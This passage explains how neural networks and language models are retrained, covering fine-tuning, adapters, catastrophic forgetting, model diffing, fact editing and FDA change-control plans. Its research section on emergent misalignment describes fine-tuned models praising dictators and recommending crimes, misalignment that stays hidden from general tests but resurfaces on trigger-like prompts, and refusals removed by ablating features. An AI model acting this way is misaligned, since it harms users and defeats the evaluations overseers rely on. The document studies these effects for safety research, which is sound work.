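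A fuzzy system also consists of if-then rules, but its terms can apply to a degree. In the rule "If the debt share is high, refuse the loan", for example, "high" might apply to degree 0 at a debt share of 30%, to degree 1 at 50%, and to degree 0.5 halfway between. The rule is easy to understand, but someone has to choose the 30 and the 50. Kruse (2008), in *Fuzzy neural network*, writes that there is no formal method for tuning a fuzzy system whose knowledge is incomplete or wrong, and that the work is usually slow and error-prone. He compares the two kinds of system like this:

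| | Neural networks | Fuzzy systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model of the problem | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Prior knowledge | Not necessary, since they learn from scratch | Essential |
| Learning | Several algorithms | Not possible |
| Interpretation | Black box | Simple |

Otto-von-Guericke University Magdeburg's *Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* lists other drawbacks of neural networks: developers usually can't give a network what they already know about a problem, training can take very long, and there is usually no guarantee that it will succeed. *An Introduction to Neural Networks and a Comparison with Artificial Intelligence* notes that in expert systems, learning "takes place outside the system", in the people who write the rules.

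Comparisons like these suggest that a system can be readable or adaptable but not both. Kruse and the Magdeburg group use the contrast to argue for systems that combine fuzzy rules with learning, so they have a reason to present it as stark.

### Retraining the lamp network

Network A, which computed the state of the staircase lamp, is small enough to show how a network adapts. Its output is y = h1 − 2h2, where h1 is the number of switches that are on and h2 is 1 only when both are on. Suppose an electrician rewires the staircase so that the lamp is lit when at least one switch is on. The only change is that the output must now be 1 instead of 0 when both switches are on.

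Someone with a written rule would replace "exactly one" with "at least one". To retrain the network, they only need the new example. For simplicity, let training change just the two output weights, which start at 1 and −2. With both switches on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 0, which is 1 too low. If the error is half the squared difference, the slope for each weight is the difference between the actual and correct outputs, multiplied by the value of the hidden neuron:

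- Slope for the weight on h1: (0 − 1) × 2 = −2
- Slope for the weight on h2: (0 − 1) × 1 = −1

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.2 and −1.9. The output for the new case is now 2.4 − 1.9 = 0.5, so a single step has halved the error. The table also shows where training ends if it continues.

| | Correct output | Before | After one step | Trained on the new case alone | Trained on all four cases |
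|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One switch on | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both switches on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output weights | | 1, −2 | 1.2, −1.9 | 1.4, −1.8 | 1, −1 |

Training on the new case alone brings its output to within 0.01 of the correct value in seven steps. But the network also uses the weight on h1 when only one switch is on, so the output for those cases drifts from 1 to 1.4. If the old cases stay in the training data, training on their errors corrects the weight as soon as it drifts, and the network ends up giving the right output for every case. At the same learning rate, it takes 114 steps to get every output to within 0.01.

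Nobody had to know what h1 or h2 stood for. Someone who did know could have found the answer directly, because h2 responds only when both switches are on, so halving its weight changes only that case. Training does not require this knowledge, which people rarely have for a network with billions of parameters.

The arbitrary units of the hidden neurons do affect how a network learns. Network B gives the same output as network A for every input, but it learns differently from the same example. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes its output for two switches from 0 to about 10, and further steps make the output worse. At 0.01, one step corrects the output almost exactly, but the output for a single switch rises to 1.5 rather than 1.4.

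The bank's 0.40 is a limit on the debt share, and anyone who changes it has to choose another sensible limit. Training doesn't have to preserve a role like this for each weight in a network. It needs only the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and it can change any weight if this reduces the error. The same procedure can therefore adjust a network for lamps, loans or language without anyone specifying which weights are relevant.

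The same freedom leaves no readable record of the change. An employee who changes the bank's threshold can write the reason next to it. But a reader who compared only the network's files from before and after training on the new case would see that 1 became 1.4 and −2 became −1.8, not that someone had rewired a staircase.

A training procedure could also adjust parameters that have a fixed meaning, such as the 30 and the 50 in the fuzzy rule, as long as it kept the first below the second. Weights without a fixed meaning free training from restrictions of this kind. How much this helps depends on the task.

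### A van that learned new roads

Before his Humvee swerved at the bridge, Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van. He first trained it on 1,200 simulated road scenes. A computer took about six hours to generate them, and training took another 45 minutes. Simulating more complicated roads would have been impractical.

Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a version that learned from a human driver in about five minutes. It had 960 inputs, one for each pixel of a 30 × 32 image, along with five hidden neurons and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. That makes 4,950 weights. Training repeated four steps:

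1. The camera recorded the road, and the driver's steering at that moment served as the correct answer.
2. The computer shifted and rotated the image to make 14 more, as if the van were off-centre or at an angle, and calculated how to steer back. A good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to recover from a mistake.
3. The 15 new images replaced 15 of the 200 in a store. Each took the place of an older image with a similar steering direction.
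4. The network took one training step on all 200 images.

The network learned a road in about 50 rounds of training, using some 50 camera images taken while a person drove a third of a mile at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, over twice as fast as any other sensor-based system had driven the van. Pomerleau used this method to train separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Other networks used a laser scanner to follow roads in total darkness.

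A programmer would have had to decide which features mattered on each kind of road, write detectors for them, and write a procedure for steering by them. ALVINN's hidden neurons became detectors for painted lines when trained on multi-lane roads, and for road edges and road-shaped areas when trained on single-lane roads. An earlier paper by Pomerleau, *ALVINN*, reported that the network's internal representation differed dramatically depending on its training conditions.

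The store of 200 images had the same purpose as the old cases in the lamp example. On a long straight stretch, a network that learned only from the latest image would forget how to handle curves and would always steer straight ahead.

Pomerleau used networks where he couldn't easily say what to look for, but wrote a readable rule where one sentence was enough. He found it more efficient to train several specialised networks than one for all roads, so he needed a way to decide which network should steer. To combine a network that followed the road with one that avoided obstacles, he wrote a rule to follow the road unless the obstacle network's output was a sharp turn.

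### Fine-tuning and adapters

Pomerleau could train a new network for every road because each took five minutes. Training a large language model from scratch is too expensive for this, so developers usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can use far less text than the original training. In one experiment from *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, one three-thousandth as much.

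Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight tables:

new table = W + BA

W is the original table, and B and A are two thin tables whose product, the correction, has the same shape as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, those two tables contain only 16,000 weights in total. The correction is then a sum of eight pieces like those in parameter decomposition.

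Developers can store the adapter for each task in a separate file and remove it from the model to restore the original. They know exactly which numbers they added, but those numbers are no easier to interpret than any other weights.

In the experiment with mathematical text, Marek and colleagues found that the model with an adapter learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old than with ordinary fine-tuning, even though an adapter changes so little. They used the same small learning rate for every method, which may not have suited the adapter, so this is weak evidence about adapters in general.

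### Changing behaviour through the prompt

A language model can also adapt without further training. If a user puts instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt, the text given to the model, its answers will often follow them. The parameters stay the same, and only the activations change.

The lamp network can do something similar if it has a third input, c, that says which wiring the staircase has:

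- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + c − 2)
- y = h1 − 2h2 + h3

If c is 0, h3 is 0 for every setting of the switches, and the lamp follows the old wiring. If c is 1, h3 is 1 when both switches are on, and the lamp follows the new wiring. Changing c changes the network's behaviour immediately, and changing it back restores the old behaviour. But this works only because the weights already handle both kinds of wiring. If the electrician chose a third kind, there might be no value of c that produces it.

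Marek and colleagues came across an example of this in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that Meta trained to answer users' messages. When they gave it only the marker that opens a text, with no message, it wrote the beginnings of ordinary documents, including a report on a medical trial, an essay on the origins of Cinderella and a piece of Python code. Although the model normally replies to a user, the same parameters could still produce text like the material from its first stage of training.

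People can read the instructions in a prompt, so prompting leaves a better record of how a model was adapted than fine-tuning does. But the record shows only what the user asked for, not how the model produced its answer. The adaptation also lasts only while the prompt is in use, so the next user starts with the original behaviour.

### Forgetting

In the lamp example, training on the new case alone spoiled two of the old answers. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called this problem catastrophic interference in 1989, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. The problem limits how easily a network can adapt, because developers have to protect what the network already does well.

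Marek and colleagues trained a language model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

The usual remedy is replay, mixing old examples into the new training data, as Pomerleau did. Developers often can't do this with a language model because the original data is secret or too large. But a language model can write text that resembles its training data, so before each new task, Marek and colleagues had a copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks. With these in the training data, the model learned all four tasks without forgetting any.

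For larger models, they added a penalty to the training error:

total error = error on the new data + λ × change on the old data

Here λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The change on the old data is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved and is zero if they haven't changed. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the original model's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and the new one gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

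Marek and colleagues tested this by teaching the small Llama model Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its Verilog but lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty prevented almost all of that loss, whether the old data came from the model itself or from a public substitute for Meta's data. But when they used the substitute as ordinary training text, without the penalty, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest this may be because the model then had to learn a second set of new material.

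These are good results, but three tests can't rule out other losses. Marek and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. General-knowledge questions would not reveal that.

### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on where its new answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely.

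In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters to make a simulated robot pick up a can. Because results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and preserving other abilities. With reinforcement learning, performance on unrelated tests hardly changed as the models improved at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, similar improvements came with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

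Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives fairly often, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the answers developers supply, even if the model would rarely give them.

They tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. For a 4, "2" and "8" were equally correct. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71% in the language models. The researchers also worked out the set of correct answers closest to the network's existing behaviour. When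 they used this set for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers seems to matter more than the training method.

How far the weights moved did not reliably indicate how much a network forgot. In the lamp network, for example, training on the new case alone moves the two output weights a distance of 0.45 from where they started, but this damages the old answers more than moving them a distance of 1, to the solution that is right everywhere.

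Two other papers also find that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but they complicate the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which reinforcement learning can cause more forgetting if the original model strongly favours one kind of answer. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which studies damage to a model's circuits, reports that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting. It also finds that reinforcement learning adapts more slowly to the new task, so developers who choose it to protect old abilities may need to train for longer. This paper and Shenfeld and colleagues used versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how well the results apply to much larger ones.

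### When a network runs out of room

Replay can't prevent forgetting if a network has no room for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes, however much text it is trained on.

They trained two models of this size on a mixture of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. The model initially trained on about 120 million tokens (20 per parameter) improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model initially trained on 100 billion tokens (about 17,000 per parameter) could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the penalty.

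Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text because small models are cheaper to run. According to Marek and colleagues, some were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. If the result holds at larger sizes, these popular models may be the hardest to update without loss.

Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving it roughly doubles the number of training steps, and beyond a certain point lowering it further doesn't help. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate without the forgetting it normally causes, and the model reached the same performance on the new material much faster.

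### When nobody has new examples

All of these methods require someone to notice a change and collect examples of the right behaviour. Until then, the lamp network will keep outputting 0 when both switches are on. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use a distribution shift, and a network may have no way of detecting one.

Written rules have an advantage here because people can revise them without examples. If a new law limits debt payments to 35% of income, the bank can change its threshold the same day. A network that learns from past repayments would need examples that reflect the new limit. In an economic downturn, the bank may wait years to find out which new borrowers repay. An employee who expects trouble can tighten the rule at once, though they may choose the wrong threshold.

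Pomerleau encountered a distribution shift when he trained ALVINN on a dirt road with a ditch on its right side. The network learned to drive in one direction, but on the way back it swerved from side to side. He examined its hidden neurons and found that they detected the road only weakly, because the road looked much like the ground around it. The network had relied on the ditch, which was on the left on the way back. Roadside grass later caused the same problem in his Humvee.

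Inputs can also differ from the training data in ways that no one would expect to matter. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Jeff Clune and his team found in 2014 that image networks could mistake wiggly lines for a starfish, or black and yellow stripes for a school bus. The same patterns fooled networks that had learned from different data.

Large language models don't usually correct themselves during use either. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models were largely static after release. They presented continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring new abilities without losing old ones, as a future goal. A model can use a correction in its prompt, but its parameters change only when someone trains it again.

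Pomerleau advised training a network on situations varied enough that it does not come to depend on passing details such as a ditch. This helps with differences that developers anticipate, but when an unanticipated difference causes a failure, they have to discover the failure before they can collect examples of it.

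## What retraining does to an explanation

An explanation describes a network as it was when researchers examined it, and further training changes the parameters. Take the explanation of network A, the staircase lamp: h1 counts the switches that are on, h2 responds only to both, and the output is h1 − 2h2. Suppose the electrician again rewires the staircase so that one switch is enough, but this time training may change every weight and bias of the hidden neurons too. At a learning rate of 0.05, a single step on the new case corrects its output exactly:

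| Switches on | h1 before | h1 after | h2 before | h2 after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.15 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |

Every part of the old explanation is still roughly right. The first neuron still approximately counts the switches that are on, the second still responds only when both are on, and the output weights have moved from 1 and −2 to 1.1 and −1.95. But the network's answer when both switches are on has changed from "off" to "on", because the small changes add up.

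### A circuit that survived fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied how the language model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A typical prompt lists seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing at random among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

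To find the attention heads involved, the researchers replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from a prompt about other boxes. They kept the heads where this did the most damage to the right answer, then dropped those that contributed little. This left 72 heads, which work in four stages:

1. Some heads gather information where the text first mentions the box.
2. Others bring it to the place where the question names the box.
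3. A third group carries it to the last word of the prompt.
4. The largest group uses it to look back at the right object and copy it.

The middle groups of heads mainly pass along the object's position in the text, not its name or the letter on the box. The researchers confirmed this by swapping in activations from other prompts and checking which object the model then named. They could not establish the first group's function this way, so they inferred it from where its heads attend.

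They then tested the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In each test, they replaced the output of all the other heads with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using an adapter | 82% | 73% |
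| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all parameters | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the circuit accounts for at least 88% of each model's performance. That is true, but it makes the circuit look a little better than it is, because training on arithmetic raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and the old circuit accounts for only six or seven of them. A fresh search in the two arithmetic models found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The extra heads did the same jobs, so the old explanation had the method right but missed more than half of the heads. The tests left all the neuron layers in place, so they would not have detected any changes there.

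In another experiment, the researchers inserted the outputs of heads from the arithmetic models into the original Llama. Outputs from the heads that copy the object were enough to raise Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This can only work if both models use nearly the same internal units, unlike networks A and B. Fine-tuning starts from existing parameters and usually changes them only a little, so it tends to preserve these units.

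Explanations are less likely to remain accurate over longer training. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which an algorithm persisted during a model's original training while the components carrying it out changed. They warn that an explanation confirmed at one stage of training may not hold at another. Prakash and colleagues point out that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models.

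### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Fine-tuning can also leave an ability intact and change what the model does with it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a. The model could therefore succeed by counting the a's and adding one, and it did poorly on strings without this pattern.

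Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. When they had fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the activations. A higher learning rate damaged some of the old ability. If the model had often counted b's in its original training, it tended to use that ability instead of the shortcut.

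They found something similar in models that write children's stories. The models first learned to write stories with plot twists, then were trained to stop. In one version, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen twists in its original training. But after both models had 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the one that had learned twists before used them in 56% of its stories, and the other in only 31%.

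A wrapper can mislead someone trying to explain a model. An auditor who had located the part that counts a's would find it intact after fine-tuning, and might wrongly conclude that the model still reports the number of a's. An auditor who looked only at the answers would wrongly think the model had lost the ability to count them. Jain and colleagues also warn that if safety training is only a wrapper, developers could remove it by accident when they fine-tune a model for something else.

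### Whether old labels still fit

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so developers would benefit if they could train one on a base model and reuse it on the chat model, the version they fine-tune to answer users.

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on its chat version for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. They failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose parameters had changed more than usual during fine-tuning. Even where the transfer worked, the autoencoders couldn't accurately reconstruct a few extreme activations, under 1% of the total, many of them at the start of a text. Retraining Mistral's autoencoder on 5 million tokens fixed this, whereas training a new one took 800 million.

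*Gemma Scope* (2024) also reports that autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B did almost as well on the chat version as ones trained on the chat version directly. *DLM-Scope* (2026) finds the same, except in the deepest layer, for a diffusion language model, which does not write strictly from left to right. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the prediction error of Gemma 2 2B by 0.86 in the base model and 0.89 in the chat model. These increases are large, so successful transfer means only that the autoencoder describes the retrained model about as well as the original, which may not be very well.

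A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features still mean the same thing. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six models. The base models' autoencoders were only 7–9% worse on the chat models. But for the roughly 13–17% of words whose activations clearly differed between the two versions, only 10–50% of the features active in either version were active in both. The autoencoders still described the activations well, but with different features.

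One study examined refusals in Gemma 2 2B, whose chat version refuses harmful requests. It picked the 64 features that rose most on harmful requests in the chat model and, separately, in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. Removing a combination of features in the chat model's set from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When the combination came from the base model's set instead, the share was still about 70%. The features that produce refusals were therefore already in the base model's full list of features, but fine-tuning had given them a new use.

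If fine-tuning changes which texts activate a feature, the feature's old label can become wrong even if the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't rise. Reusing an autoencoder saves most of the compute needed to train a new one, but someone still has to check the labels on the fine-tuned model.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an effect of fine-tuning that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, an otherwise well-behaved language model may praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

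As a control, Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a course on computer security. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The misalignment apparently depended on whether the model was helping someone learn about a flaw or hiding one in their program, rather than on the code itself.

An explanation of how the model writes code would not have predicted this. But some explanations of the original model were useful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI applied the same sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on correct or incorrect advice. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. Amplifying one of these features, which they labelled "toxic persona", made GPT-4o misaligned without any fine-tuning.

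Amplifying a feature shows that it can cause the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning produces the behaviour through that feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a small set of directions that were present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misalignment at a rate of 27.7%, and removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%.

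Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%. One likely reason is that many different weight changes can produce the same activations, so training can still produce them through other changes. Someone who compared only the two sets of parameters could easily have missed the cause.

Studies of other models have found similar results. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed the activity of only 7–27% of features, and that a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds that three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places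 in every fine-tuned version tested, though heads in the same place may have different functions.

Researchers disagree about how much these explanations account for. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that they rely too much on complicated and subjective manipulations of a model's activations, and questions whether the spread would be surprising from the base model's perspective. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some evidence that it would not be, because the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned the model's answer would be afterward.

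*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is as robust as it seems. Narrow fine-tuning again produced misalignment, but the result depended heavily on minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the model almost immediately, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick cure disappeared. These findings are a good reason to distrust any single rate of misalignment, but they don't refute the experiments with GPT-4o and Qwen, which intervened on the models directly.

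A low rate can also be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which further harmless training, or mixing harmless examples into the data, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared when a prompt resembled the original training material. This closely resembles the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found.

### Comparing a network before and after

The search for the toxic persona was an example of model diffing, which compares two networks to find what differs inside them. Its advantage is that researchers don't need to explain either network completely. If they already trust the original, they can concentrate on what changed.

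An autoencoder from the original model may have no feature for something that fine-tuning added. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features for both models. It takes in two lists of activations for the same token, x from the original model and x′ from the fine-tuned one, and computes one strength for each feature. It then rebuilds both lists from the same strengths, but with separate directions:

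- x̂ = b + f1d1 + f2d2 + ...
- x̂′ = b′ + f1d1′ + f2d2′ + ...

If d1 and d1′ are both substantially long, both models have feature 1. If the length of d1 is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. The two models can have different numbers of values in a layer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different companies, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using crosscoders trained on 100 million pairs of activations.

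*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines how crosscoders can show false differences between two models. One cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. In a common version, the penalty for a feature is λ × its strength × the combined length of its two directions, one in each model. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, and λ is 0.2. Describing it correctly in the original adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds an error of 0.1² = 0.01. Training therefore sets the original model's direction to zero, and the concept looks new even though fine-tuning only made it stronger.

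Newer crosscoders often drop this penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features, 200 per token on average in the comparison of Llama and Qwen. But Barez and colleagues say that false differences can remain. Fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and current methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis to test.

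Such tests are easiest on models that researchers have deliberately altered. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Its method reserves part of the feature list for features that the original and fine-tuned models don't share. It found a relevant feature in all ten cases, and the researchers confirmed each by amplifying it. An earlier crosscoder with reserved features succeeded on six models, and ordinary crosscoders succeeded on four or five. This is a clear improvement, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and an auditor of a new commercial model might not.

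Narrow fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, another 2025 paper, measured the average difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few words of unrelated text. Amplifying this difference made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. The traces were much weaker when the training data also included ordinary text, as it usually does in commercial training.

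It is also uncertain whether examining a model's internals works better than reading its answers carefully. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model compares two models' answers to the same prompts and summarises the differences. On many measures, it did as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and it works even if the models' parameters are secret. However, it can only find differences that the chosen prompts bring out, so it could miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

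### Editing a single fact

If researchers knew where a network stored a fact, they might be able to change that fact directly, without collecting new examples. The best-known attempt at this is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. A researcher might use it, for example, to try to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

1. They give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record all its activations.
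2. They run the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris".
3. They restore the original activations one place at a time and note where this brings "Paris" back. This is called causal tracing. It mostly pointed to neuron layers near the middle of the model, at the last word of the subject.
4. In one of those layers, they treat a table of weights, W, as a memory. The list of values that enters it for "Eiffel Tower" is the key, k, and what comes out, Wk, is the stored value.
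5. They use gradient descent to find a new value, v, that makes the model answer "Rome".
6. They change W so that k now produces v, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The last step is easiest to see with two weights. Let W be (1, 0), and let an output of 1 stand for Paris and −1 for Rome. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), so their outputs are 1 and 0.6, both on the Paris side. Changing W to (−1, 0) moves the tower to Rome, but it also moves the Louvre to the Rome side, with an output of −0.6. Changing W to (−1, 1.5) gives −1 for the tower and leaves the Louvre at 0.6. ROME searches for a change like this second one, using statistics on how often keys occur in ordinary text. The change is a rank-one piece, like those in parameter decomposition.

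In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer of a model would be best to edit. Edits often worked just as well, or better, in layers where tracing had not located the fact. Successful edits are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

Suppose a network's output is h1 + h2, where h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Tracing would correctly find that the answer comes from h1. But someone who wants an output of −1 can leave h1 alone and set h2 to −2. The best place to override an answer can differ from the place that supplies it, so a successful edit is weak evidence for an explanation of where the fact was stored.

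Editing a fact should also change the answers that depend on it. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy and not suggest taking a train to Paris to see it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with about 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often failed to change such related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In an expert system, the tower's location could be a single entry that every relevant rule looks up, so changing it would update all the conclusions drawn from it. ROME finds a change to the weights that produces one new answer, but the model may not use the same weights to answer a question about travel.

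### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical regulators have to make decisions about neural networks before researchers have solved these problems. If a device maker keeps a network's parameters fixed after approval, regulators call the algorithm locked. The tests that supported its approval still describe the network used on patients, but the network can't adjust to a new type of scanner or a different group of patients. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning while in use, so after a while the tests describe an earlier version of the network.

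The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for permission to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a separate authorisation for each significant one, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the FDA first put forward the idea in 2019. A plan should have three parts. For a network that flags bleeding on head scans, they might look like this:

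- **The planned modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the network on images from two new types of scanner.
- **A method for developing, validating and implementing them.** It specifies which images it will collect, how it will train the network, which tests the new version must pass and how hospitals will receive it.
- **An assessment of their impact.** Retraining could make the network worse on older scanners, so the tests will include images from those too.

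The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labelling, quality systems and when a change still needs a new application. If the manufacturer in the example also wanted its network to detect tumours, the plan for new scanners would not cover that change. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding.

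None of the three parts requires anyone to know how the network recognises bleeding. The plan limits what the manufacturer may change and requires the manufacturer to choose the tests before seeing the results. This is a sensible way to handle a network whose explanation might no longer be correct after retraining, and tests on older scanners directly check for catastrophic forgetting. A network that only flags bleeding can also behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways than a language model that can be asked anything.

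But the tests have to cover the cases that go wrong. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 scans, of which 20 come from children, and retraining lowers the network's accuracy on those 20 from 95% to 60%. Those seven extra errors lower overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so the network could easily pass. A separate threshold for children would catch the problem, if the manufacturer thought to include one in the plan.

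## Whether a system can learn from data and stay readable

The tests in an FDA plan check a retrained network's answers because nobody can read the network itself. If a system learned from examples and stayed readable, its developers could inspect the change directly. Researchers have tried several such designs since the early 1990s. A design can be accurate and readable but hard to adjust, or readable and adjustable but inaccurate, so developers need to measure accuracy, readability and adjustability separately. They nearly always measure accuracy, sometimes readability, and rarely adjustability.

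### Fuzzy rules that learn

A neuro-fuzzy system consists of fuzzy rules, but training, rather than a person, sets the numbers in them, such as the 30 and the 50 that define a "high" debt share. By Kruse's definition, people can read the system as a set of fuzzy rules before, during and after training.

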